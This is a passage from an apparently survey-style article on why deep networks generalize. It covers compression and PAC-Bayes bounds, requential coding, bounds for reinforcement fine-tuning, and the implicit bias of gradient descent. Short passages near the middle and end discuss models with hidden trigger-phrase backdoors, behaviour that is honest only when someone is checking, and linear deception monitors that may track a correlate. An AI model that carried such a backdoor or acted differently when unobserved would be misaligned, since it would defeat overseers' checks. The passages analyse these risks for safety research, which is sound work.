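With a file of 1,000 bits, 100,000 training examples and $\delta$ at 1%, the gap is at most 5.9 percentage points. For a file of a billion bits and a million examples, the formula gives a bound of 18.6, which is useless because the gap can never exceed 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points takes about 35 training examples per bit, and the bound reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per example.

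Unlike VC dimension, file length can distinguish the two networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Anyone who has the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and a network that fits random labels on them can recover the labels by running the network on the images. The network's file must therefore almost always be at least about as long as the list of labels, which is enough to make the bound vacuous. A network trained on the true labels doesn't have this minimum length. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) proved more generally that the more a procedure overfits, the less the networks it returns can be compressed.

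According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, such a bound can be computed by training a network with any method, then putting its training error and compressed file size into the formula. The length of the network's shortest possible description, its Kolmogorov complexity, can't be computed in general, but the compressed file size can be used instead because a longer file only loosens the bound. Gastpar and colleagues' theorem still applies, though, and a good network gets a bad bound if the chosen code gives it a long description.

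### What PAC-Bayes adds

Trained networks usually keep working when their weights change slightly, so a file that records every weight to many digits wastes bits. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") charge only for the precision a network needs. The learner chooses a prior $P$, a probability distribution over weight settings, before seeing the data. After training it names a second distribution $Q$, such as a cloud of settings around the trained weights. Bazinet and colleagues give a standard form of the theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

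$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]\le \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[L_S(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The complexity term is now the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over $Q$ of $\ln\big(Q(h)/P(h)\big)$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on a single model with prior probability $2^{-L}$, the divergence is $L\ln 2$, and the bound matches the compression bound apart from a small logarithmic term.

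Suppose the prior for a single weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training sets the weight to 0.5. If the network works only when the weight stays within about 0.01 of that value, we can take $Q$ to be normal with standard deviation 0.01, and the weight takes 6.1 bits. If the network still works when the weight is off by about 0.5, $Q$ can have standard deviation 0.5, and the weight takes 0.64 bits. A million such weights would take 640,000 bits, compared with 32 million in the usual 32-bit format.

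In exchange, the guarantee covers a network that draws new weights from $Q$ for every prediction, not the network with fixed weights that people intend to use, although the two may behave similarly.

### From handwritten digits to photographs

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. They used a two-class version of the MNIST digits. They started from the weights that SGD had found, placed a Gaussian distribution around them, and used gradient descent again to adjust its centre and widths to minimize the bound itself. Across several architectures, the bounds on the error were between 16% and 22%, while the error on fresh examples was about 3%. As it should, the same method gave vacuous bounds on noisy labels.

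The hypothesis behind this bound was that SGD finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearby weight settings is almost as good. The bound supports this for the networks tested, since a small volume would have taken too many bits to specify. It doesn't explain why SGD ends up in such regions.

*Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, used a similar property. If noise injected into a network's layers fades as it passes through later layers, a simpler network exists that performs nearly as well. The code length of the simpler network then gives a generalization bound. The bound was still vacuous, and it covered only the simpler network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021), by Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, extended the argument to the original network.

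Zhou and colleagues compressed the trained network more directly, by running existing compression software. Their method deletes most of the weights, rounds the rest to a few shared values, and stores each remaining weight's position with a short index to its value. Because the compressed network also tolerates noise in its weights, they could use the PAC-Bayes argument to subtract some bits from the description length. This gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, an error of at most 96.5%. Random guessing among 1,000 categories gives an error of 99.9%, so the result mainly showed that a non-vacuous bound was possible.

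*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, improved the compression by restricting training to a small random subspace of the possible weight settings. This cut the file for MNIST from 6.23 kilobytes to 0.38 and the bound from 46% to 11.55%. On ImageNet the file shrank from 358 kilobytes to 46.3, but the bound fell only to 94.1%. By the simple formula, a file of 46.3 kilobytes allows a gap of about 32 points, so most of the 94.1% is presumably the training error of the compressed network. A smaller file tightens the guarantee on the gap, but too much compression makes the network inaccurate.

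For CIFAR-10, the 2022 method reached a bound of 16.6%. A bound that low can depend heavily on what the learner is allowed to treat as known in advance. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-10 training data, treated the result as given, and then compressed only the change that further training made. The change took up about 0.03 kilobytes, and the bound was 20%. This compressed network was the surrogate behind their 35% bound for the full network. But they report that the further training improved the network only marginally, if at all, so the other half of the data served much like an ordinary held-out test of a network that had already learned the task.

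### Language models

A language model with a billion weights may need a file of billions of bits, but it also trains on many billions of tokens. Lotfi and colleagues extended compression bounds to language models in 2024, first by training a small compressible adapter and then by counting individual tokens as data points instead of whole sequences. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. This loss has no upper limit, so they create one by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions.

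In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models trained in the "compute-optimal" way, with about 20 tokens for every weight. They compressed each model by rounding its weights to 4 bits. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a training set of $D$ tokens, their bound on the gap is roughly

$$C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,\qquad C=\frac{L\ln 2}{D},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies. Four bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight make $C$ about 0.14. With a vocabulary of 50,257, the terms without $\Sigma$ then add up to 2.0 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats, so there is room for a meaningful guarantee. At 1 bit per weight those terms would fall to 0.64.

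Because consecutive tokens are not independent, the theorem redefines the "expected loss" it bounds. This loss is an average over the contexts that occurred in the training data, with only the next token redrawn. The bound therefore covers other ways the training text could have continued at each point. Extending it to entirely new documents requires a further assumption.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter code. An older method, prequential coding, encodes the training data instead of the weights. The receiver starts with the same untrained model, decodes each batch and trains on it, and so arrives at the same final model. This means the code includes every random detail of the data. At 5 bits per token, 2 billion tokens would take 10 billion bits, even if the model had stopped learning halfway through.

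Requential coding removes most of this cost by letting the model being coded, called the student, produce its own training data:

1. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the student, the same training procedure and the same seed for a random number generator.
2. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. The shared seed makes both lists the same.
3. The sender also has a teacher, usually a model of the same design that is training on real data. A selection rule picks a candidate in such a way that the chosen batch is distributed like a sample from the teacher.
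4. The sender transmits only the candidate's number.
5. Both copies of the student train on the chosen batch, so they stay identical, and the process repeats.

If the teacher gives a batch $2^k$ times the probability that the student does, the sender has to search about $2^k$ candidates to find one like it. Writing down that candidate's number takes about $k$ bits, and the receiver can decode it without the teacher. On average, a step takes roughly the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's, in bits, plus a small overhead.

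For example, suppose the student gives heads a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gives it 3/4. Sending a particular sequence of 1,000 flips to this student takes 1,000 bits. Requential coding only has to send some sequence of 1,000 flips with the teacher's statistics, which takes about 189 bits plus an overhead of about 20. Once the student has learned the teacher's probabilities, a particular sequence still takes 811 bits because the flips are random, while requential coding needs only the overhead.

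Nobody could send a large model this way, because the search for each batch takes exponentially long. But the bound only requires that the code exists, so Qiu and colleagues sample batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They also prove that the real file length would stay close to this sum, and estimate a deviation of less than 1% in a test with 100 million weights.

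They applied the method to transformers trained on web text, text split into single characters, and small greyscale images. For models with 100 million weights, it used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding. Compute-optimal language models compressed to about 1 bit per weight, and larger models needed fewer bits per weight.

Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights rose a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of up to eight models shortened the code too. This supports Hubinger's guess that larger models are essentially simpler, although some of the reduction comes from the extra computation they use for decoding. Qiu and colleagues think smaller models might compress further if larger ones helped to code their training data.

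Shorter codes gave tighter bounds. On text tokenized by character, with 2 billion training tokens, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give 4.56 nats. With compute-optimal training, the guaranteed gap for the largest of these models was 0.26 nats. The bounds were also tighter than those from a hypothetical 4-bit compressor that loses no accuracy. If the number of bits per weight keeps falling as a power of model size, the guaranteed gap will eventually vanish, but that is an extrapolation from models of at most a billion weights.

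The same bound predicts overfitting when a model trains repeatedly on the same text. With 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass, and further passes lowered the training loss by less than they added to the code. This rise is partly built into the method, because the code can only grow as training continues, even if the model forgets what it learned earlier. The bound must therefore rise once the training loss levels off. The timing of the rise is still informative, and no method that uses only the final weights could have predicted it.

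### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

Developers now give language models much of their reasoning ability through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model learns from the score. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training on models with billions of weights. The bounds treat the pretrained model as given, so their complexity term covers only the change that fine-tuning makes.

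The model's answers are random, which adds a source of error beyond the choice of prompts. Zhu and colleagues handle this with a known trick. A model can sample a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. If all the noise is drawn beforehand, the answer depends only on the prompt, the noise and the model, so the usual argument applies to prompts and noise together.

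Ordinary fine-tuning changes far too many numbers to give a useful bound, so they work in stages. They first fine-tune a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, without trying to keep the change small. They then train a student that can change the same base model only through 3,984 numbers, 16 for each of 249 parts of the network. The student writes answers and gets feedback on every token from the teacher's probabilities. Finally, they round each number to one of five shared values and compress the result to less than a kilobyte.

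The bound doesn't depend on how the student was found, so it includes no penalty for the teacher's capacity. The small student can also be trained directly by reinforcement learning, but this lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

For an update of $L$ bits and $n$ training prompts, the guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2\times 4096}}+\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+2\ln L+\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

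The first term arises because they measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training prompts, and the 64 is the number of answers they sampled for each. With $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives these penalties:

| Domain | Training prompts | Update (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
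| Writing database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Zhu and colleagues report bounds within 6 to 11% of the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51% above the base model's accuracy. The comparison with the base model matters more, because it means the improvement from fine-tuning can't all be memorization of the training prompts. The student retained 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, but the bounds don't apply to the teacher.

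The argument also requires the base model to be independent of the training prompts. The mathematics questions come from a public collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so the base model's pretraining data may include some of these questions. If so, the bound for mathematics would not strictly hold.

Zhu and colleagues allow for tools and environments that respond randomly, as long as the randomness follows a fixed pattern. They exclude environments that change between training and use, such as live tool interfaces. This is a serious restriction for AI agents, which increasingly work with live websites and other people's software. For prompts from a different domain, they need labelled examples from that domain, and the length of the update then drops out of the formula, leaving an ordinary test on new data.

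Developers who adapt a model by rewriting its prompt can use the same mathematics, treating the prompt as the hypothesis and the probability a language model assigns to it as the prior. Earlier work had bounded the error of optimized prompts to within a few percentage points with plenty of data. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to bound the error with only 150 to 300 online comments, which a model had to classify as hate speech or not.

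Telling the prior model what the task was meant that likely prompts could be encoded in fewer bits. The best bound on the error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt that the search had optimized for accuracy alone had a vacuous bound and a test error of 14.1%. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so it isn't clear that the shorter prompt was really better.

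### What a certificate covers

Like the classical guarantees, a compression bound limits only the average of one chosen loss on data like the training data. The loss can differ from the one used in training. For example, a developer could score the model's answers to the training prompts by whether they help someone commit a crime, and get a bound on how often answers to new prompts of the same kind would be scored as doing so. The bound would not count any harmful answers that the scoring misses.

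Suppose that none of the answers to 100,000 training prompts is harmful and the model has a 1,000-bit description. A bound of 5.9 points still permits harmful answers to 5.9% of new prompts, or 59,000 a day for a service that receives a million. When the training error is exactly zero, a sharper bound is available. A model with true error above $\varepsilon$ gets $n$ examples right with probability at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, so the same sharing-out of $\delta$ gives

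$$L_D(h)\le\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

which is 0.7% here. Bringing it down to one prompt in 10,000 would take about 7 million training prompts, all of them with harmless answers. Some failures would be unacceptable even at that rate.

A short description also leaves almost as much room for a hidden rule as a long one. A rule that makes a model misbehave whenever a certain 20-character phrase appears might add 160 bits for the phrase and a few more for the instruction. Adding 160 bits to a 1,000-bit description raises the bound from 5.9 points to 6.4. If the phrase never occurs in the training data, the rule doesn't change the training error.

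Compression can also remove the behaviour that a safety case is about. Most of these methods certify a compressed network, chosen for its low average loss and short description, rather than the original. If the original has a rare harmful behaviour, removing it shortens the description and barely changes the average loss. The compressed network may then be safer than the one people use. Bazinet and colleagues' disagreement test accounts for the difference in average error between the two networks, but counting disagreements on ordinary inputs is a poor way to find a difference that appears on one input in a million.

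Testing the finished model on fresh data usually gives a tighter bound on its error than compression does. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, concede the same about their own bound, which counts the features active inside a model. They defend it as a way to learn what makes the model generalize. Compression bounds share this advantage over a plain test because they connect good performance to a property of the trained network. They also let developers train on all their data and compare as many models as they like without invalidating the guarantee.

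However, it is hard to tell from file length which function a network has learned. In Zhu and colleagues' SQL task, the base model scored 0.04 and the certified score after fine-tuning was 0.56. Training penalized answers that lacked certain formatting tags, so the improvement may come partly from learning to add the tags and partly from learning to write better queries. The length of the update, 7,987 bits, doesn't show how much each contributed. Similarly, "do what the user wants" and "do what the user wants while someone is checking" might both have short descriptions. If someone was always checking during training, both would have the same training error and nearly the same bound.

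## Which solution gradient descent selects

A compression bound covers whichever network training produces, but it doesn't predict which one that will be. When many weight settings fit the data equally well, the training algorithm can lead to some of them and not others. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys the large literature on this implicit bias. In linear regression we can calculate the bias exactly.

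### The smallest solution

Suppose a linear model has more weights than training examples. Gradient descent on the squared error repeats the step

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta X^\top(Xw-y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ lists their outputs. The last term is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. If the weights start at zero, they therefore always remain a combination of training inputs, $w=X^\top a$ for some list of numbers $a$.

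Now suppose training reaches weights $w$ that fit the data exactly. Any other exact solution has the form $w+v$ with $Xv=0$. Then $w\cdot v=a\cdot Xv=0$, so $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, and by Pythagoras

$$\|w+v\|^2=\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2.$$

Every other solution is longer, so gradient descent has found the one with the smallest norm.

If the only training example has input $(1,2)$ and output 5, the weights $(5,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$ all fit it, as does every other point on the line $w_1+2w_2=5$. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves from zero to $(0.5,1)$, then to $(0.75,1.5)$, halving the error each time as it approaches $(1,2)$. If it starts at $(2,-1)$ instead, it converges to $(3,1)$, because no step changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the training input.

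Other algorithms reach different solutions from the same starting point. A method that moves every weight by the same amount, as a simplified version of Adam does, ends at $(5/3,5/3)$, the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. A method that changes only the weight with the steepest gradient ends at $(0,2.5)$, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

How we write the model also affects which solution gradient descent selects. If we replace each weight with a difference of two squares, $u_i^2-v_i^2$, and train the $u$'s and $v$'s, the model can still express exactly the same linear functions. But gradient descent with very small steps ends near the weights $(1,2)$ if all four numbers start at 10, and near $(0.02,2.49)$ if they start at 0.01. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) analyses networks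 of this kind and finds that the starting scale, the depth and the loss function all affect the bias.

### Classifiers and margins

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the model's score for an example, signed so that it is positive when the model is right. This loss never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, it can always lower the loss by scaling up its weights, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction can converge.

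Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if some linear rule separates the two categories perfectly, the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. This happens because the loss falls exponentially as a point's score rises. A training point with a score of 10 affects the next step about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20, so eventually only the points nearest the boundary matter. The starting weights also stop mattering, but slowly, because the weights grow only with the logarithm of the training time.

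Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result in 2019 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. If gradient descent takes very small steps, a smoothed version of the margin relative to the size of the weights never decreases once the training loss is low enough. The direction of the weights tends towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing this margin. Such a point need not have the largest margin, so the theorem is weaker than the linear one.

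### Low rank, and why no norm describes it

Matrix factorization learns a table of numbers, such as viewers' ratings of films, as a product of two or more matrices, which amounts to a neural network without nonlinearities. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites several results in which gradient descent on such networks finds approximately low-rank solutions.

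In a product of two layers, the gradient for each layer is proportional to the other layer, so strong patterns grow faster. If $s$ is the current strength of a pattern and $\sigma$ its strength in the target, then in the simplest case

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=2s(\sigma-s).$$

Suppose the target has one pattern of strength 4 and another of strength 1, and the network starts with both at 0.0001. When the stronger pattern is half learned, the weaker one has only reached about 0.0014. The network learns the patterns almost one at a time, and if there are few measurements, it may fit them all before learning many patterns.

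*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) restates a theorem for two linear layers. If the measurements approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, and training starts from very small random weights and takes small steps, then gradient descent recovers the true low-rank matrix almost exactly after a suitable number of steps. The probability of this approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

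One might hope that low rank is just another case of a small norm. Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen found a counterexample in 2020. The task is to complete the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}x&a\\ b&c\end{pmatrix}$$

when the training data specify $a=b=1$ and $c=0$ but leave $x$ free. The usual norms are smallest at $x=0$. However, if the layers start out suitably balanced, gradient descent with tiny steps never changes the sign of the determinant, $xc-ab$. If the determinant starts positive, $xc$ must stay above $ab$. As $a$ and $b$ approach 1 and $c$ approaches 0, $x$ must therefore grow without limit. It is already above 98 when $a$ and $b$ are 0.99 and $c$ is 0.01. Every norm of the matrix goes to infinity, while the matrix gets closer to rank one relative to its size.

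### Flat minima

Another proposal describes gradient descent's bias by the shape of the loss around the solution. A minimum is flat, rather than sharp, if small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the tendency of flat minima to generalize better is fairly robust, despite some counterexamples. Flat minima also get better PAC-Bayes bounds.

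Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the main objection to explaining generalization by flatness in 2017. A network with a single ReLU unit can compute $a\max(bx,0)$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive. Doubling $b$ and halving $a$ leaves its output unchanged. If the only training example is $x=1$ with output 1, the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ is zero whenever $ab=1$. The largest curvature there is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for weights of 1 and 1 but about 10,000 for weights of 0.01 and 100. The two networks give the same answer to every input, so flatness in this sense can't explain why a network generalizes. The same rescaling works between the layers of any ReLU network.

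The objection is right about the definition, but flatness could still be a useful indicator among networks trained in similar ways. Gradient descent with small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant in this example, so weights that start out similar in size don't drift to 0.01 and 100. We can also measure flatness by making proportional changes to the weights. Raising both weights by 1% changes the output by about 2% in either network. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, sharpness measures were among the best predictors of the generalization gap.

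Training might also end up in flat regions for a simpler reason: they are bigger. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) measured the volumes of minima for different amounts of training data and found sharp minima that generalize well but have such small volumes that training is unlikely to find them. With more data, these minima become larger relative to the others.

### Guessing the weights

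If volume decides the outcome, gradient descent may not be responsible for it. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an algorithm called guess and check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it fits all the training labels, and otherwise starts again. Random answers would match $n$ binary labels with probability $1/2^n$, so the method is practical only for tiny training sets.

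Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions fill far more of the space of weights than bad ones, so almost any method that fits the data will find a good one. They guessed weights at random for LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, until it fit a training set of between 2 and 32 images from two categories of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet can fit such a training set perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, yet the networks found by guessing had test accuracy comparable to those trained with SGD.

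However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks whose training loss was similar after the weights were normalized, and they acknowledge that SGD would otherwise have done much better. Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the comparison also put SGD at a disadvantage by starting it from weights between −1 and 1. With weights that large, the loss is tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly, so the gradients almost vanish and training effectively stops before the margin has grown.

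Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 networks trained by SGD and 2,000 found by guessing, all of which fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same because rescaling a layer doesn't change a ReLU network's predicted labels. Running SGD from the guessed networks, which already fitted every label, improved almost all of them.

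The architecture and the optimizer both contribute. Guessing uses no gradients, but its accuracy is 33 points above chance, which is about 50% on this task. One reason is that random networks tend to compute simple functions. SGD adds another 13 or 14 points. Widening the networks helped SGD but made little difference to guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimizer. Adding layers hurt guessing and either hurt SGD or made no difference, which they attribute to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

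Alexander and colleagues proved that the effects of width and depth can differ in this way, although depth helps in their setting. In matrix factorization, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data as the layers get wider. The entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measured part of the matrix gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent does recover the matrix in the two-layer linear case, so the optimizer is necessary there. A product of many random matrices, however, is close to rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, guess and check approaches perfect recovery as depth increases. The two theorems use different assumptions about the random weights, and neither covers ReLU networks.

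### Larger training sets

The experiments with guessing stop at 32 images, and the advantage of SGD might shrink with more data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 images with the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm moves at random through the possible weight settings and becomes less likely to revisit combinations of training and test accuracy that it has seen often. Once all combinations turn up about equally often, the strength of the penalty on each one gives an estimate of how many settings produce it. Even with every weight limited to −1 or +1, some runs took more than 600 hours.

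The table compares two test accuracies, in percent: the most common one among networks that fit every training label, and the average from full-batch gradient descent. The network has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

| Training images | MNIST: random | MNIST: gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST: random | Fashion-MNIST: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
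| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap on MNIST falls from 30.2 points to 13.5, and on Fashion-MNIST from 27.1 to 9.1. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with experiments on larger data sets, where typical networks with low training loss often did as well as those SGD found.

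The trend is less clear in the ratio of error rates. With 30 MNIST images, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those found by gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Both methods improve with more data, so we should expect the gap in points to narrow somewhat even if gradient descent keeps its relative advantage.

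Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random solutions can generalize in deep ReLU networks with real-valued weights. Their learner draws uniformly from all the weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data in a network of width $W$ and depth $D$. Suppose a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, could have produced the labels. Then the probability that the random network is off by more than a small tolerance on a new input is at most about

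$$\frac{wdWD}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, and a smaller one of width 10 and depth 3, the numerator is 300,000. The large network has roughly 10 million weights and a VC dimension of the order of 100 million, so the classical bound would need about 300 times as much data.

The proof places the small network inside the large one and switches off the spare units with negative biases. The weights leading out of those units can then take any value without affecting the output, so one small solution corresponds to an enormous volume of parameter settings in the large network. With enough data, this volume is far larger than the volume of settings that fit the training set by luck.

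Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, but if a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, their bound doesn't fall below about $W\varepsilon$. At a width of 1,000, the bound is uninformative unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. The bound for correct labels also gets worse with width, so it doesn't conflict with the result of Alexander and colleagues. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic and use it to isolate what the architecture contributes, so the theorem doesn't show how much an optimizer adds.

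### Optimizers with a different bias

Muon, one of the most prominent alternatives to Adam for large networks, has a different bias from gradient descent even in simple models. Its idealized version, spectral gradient descent, treats all directions equally, so the patterns of strength 4 and 1 would grow at the same speed, and the weaker one would finish growing when the stronger had reached a quarter of its final strength. Braun and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of two-layer linear regression in which spectral updates also suppressed gradient descent's tendency to learn patterns one after another.

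For linear classifiers on separable data, spectral gradient descent also maximizes a margin, but in a different norm. Several classifiers can tie for the largest margin in that norm, so the theorem doesn't always identify which one training reaches. Braun and colleagues worked out which one it reaches in their model of noisy data with shortcuts. They also found that the classifier could fit every label and generalize well after a single spectral step, and that further training then made it generalize substantially worse.

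Earlier evidence about which solution training selects may no longer apply if a developer switches from Adam to Muon, or changes the scale of the initial weights or the stopping time.

### Measuring the bias

The theorems cover mostly simple models, so *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the bias from a trained network. The method starts with a candidate penalty, such as $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, and estimates how strong it would have to be for the network's weights to minimize the sum of training loss and penalty. At such a minimum the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, so the method picks the $\lambda$ that brings them closest to cancelling.

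In the example with one equation, if we stop after the first step, at $(0.5,1)$, the gradient of the loss is $(-2.5,-5)$ and that of the penalty is $\lambda(0.5,1)$. These cancel when $\lambda=5$, so ridge regression with that $\lambda$ gives exactly the same weights. If we stop after the second step, the matching $\lambda$ is about 1.7. Early stopping thus acts as a penalty on large weights that gets weaker as training continues.

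Rudoler and colleagues recovered this effect and several penalties they had deliberately added. They also estimated how much dropout acts like a penalty on squared weights in deep networks, where nobody has a formula. To check an estimate, they can remove the feature under study, train with the estimated penalty in its place and see whether they get the same model. A close match between gradients doesn't guarantee the same model, and the method can't easily distinguish candidate penalties with similar gradients.

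The example also shows that the method, which detects departures from minimizing the training loss, can miss a bias that only decides between perfect fits. As training approaches $(1,2)$, the gradient of the loss vanishes and the estimate of $\lambda$ goes to zero, even though gradient descent is converging to the smallest of infinitely many solutions. Examining each update separately doesn't help, because every update here follows the gradient of the loss exactly.

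Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, treat implicit bias as a matter of the order in which training learns patterns, as in the two-pattern example. Training reduces the error quickly along some directions in the space of a network's outputs and hardly at all along others. They prove that error left in directions where training made no progress has no effect on predictions for new inputs, even if the network's internal features change greatly during training. But the directions depend on the path that training took, so the theory is easier to use for explaining a particular run than for predicting its result beforehand.

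### From weights to goals

A safety argument can use the exact theorems when it concerns a simple model. For example, developers sometimes monitor a language model for deception with a linear classifier trained on its internal activations. If they train the classifier with plain gradient descent on the logistic loss, and the training examples are linearly separable, its direction will approach the maximum-margin one. The theorem doesn't establish whether that direction tracks deception or just something that accompanied deception in the examples.

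For larger networks, the evidence consists only of measured tendencies, mostly from image classifiers and often with very little data. Peleg and Hein's results still matter for arguments that count the possible outcomes of training. They found that SGD reliably reached networks that were rare among those that fitted the data, so the share of solutions with some property is not, by itself, the probability that training produces a solution with that property.

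No theorem yet predicts which goals or policies a language model will learn from training. The known results concern norms, margins and ranks, and nobody knows how to translate a description such as "honest only when someone is checking" into these terms. Experimenters can fine-tune a model on data consistent with two policies and see which one it adopts, but the result may not hold for other models or training procedures.

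In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that a general theory is coming, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with physics. They point to models that researchers can solve exactly, simplifications that appear at infinite width or depth, and simple laws for how loss falls as networks grow. Researchers can also increasingly predict good training settings for large networks from small ones, and different networks often develop similar internal representations. Unlike most complex systems, a neural network has known equations of motion, and experimenters can record every weight and gradient.

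These are good reasons to expect progress, and Simon and colleagues count safety among the theory's purposes. They hope it will give regulators clearer terms for describing AI systems and support mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. But the work they describe mainly predicts coarse averages, which can hide rare failures. An account of how internal representations form might be more useful for safety, if a model's goals depend on representations that researchers can identify. Simon and colleagues want their theory to cover representations, but they also say it should not try to describe everything. Whether it would cover goals remains open.

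## Whether a preference for simple functions explains generalization

Small norm, low rank and flatness are different properties, but many researchers treat them all as forms of simplicity. They propose that a network could fit almost anything, but training tends to find a simple function among those that fit the training data. They also propose that real data mostly follow simple patterns, so the simple function usually does well on new data too. The evidence that training favors simple functions is much better than the evidence that real data follow simple patterns.

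### A flexible model with a preference

Andrew Gordon Wilson defends the proposal in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He calls the preference a soft inductive bias, because it ranks the functions in a large class without excluding any. His main example is a polynomial of high degree, $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx^j$, which the learner fits by minimizing

$$\text{error on the data}+\sum_j\gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1.$$

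The penalty on each coefficient grows with the power of $x$ it multiplies, so the learner uses high powers only when fitting the data requires them.

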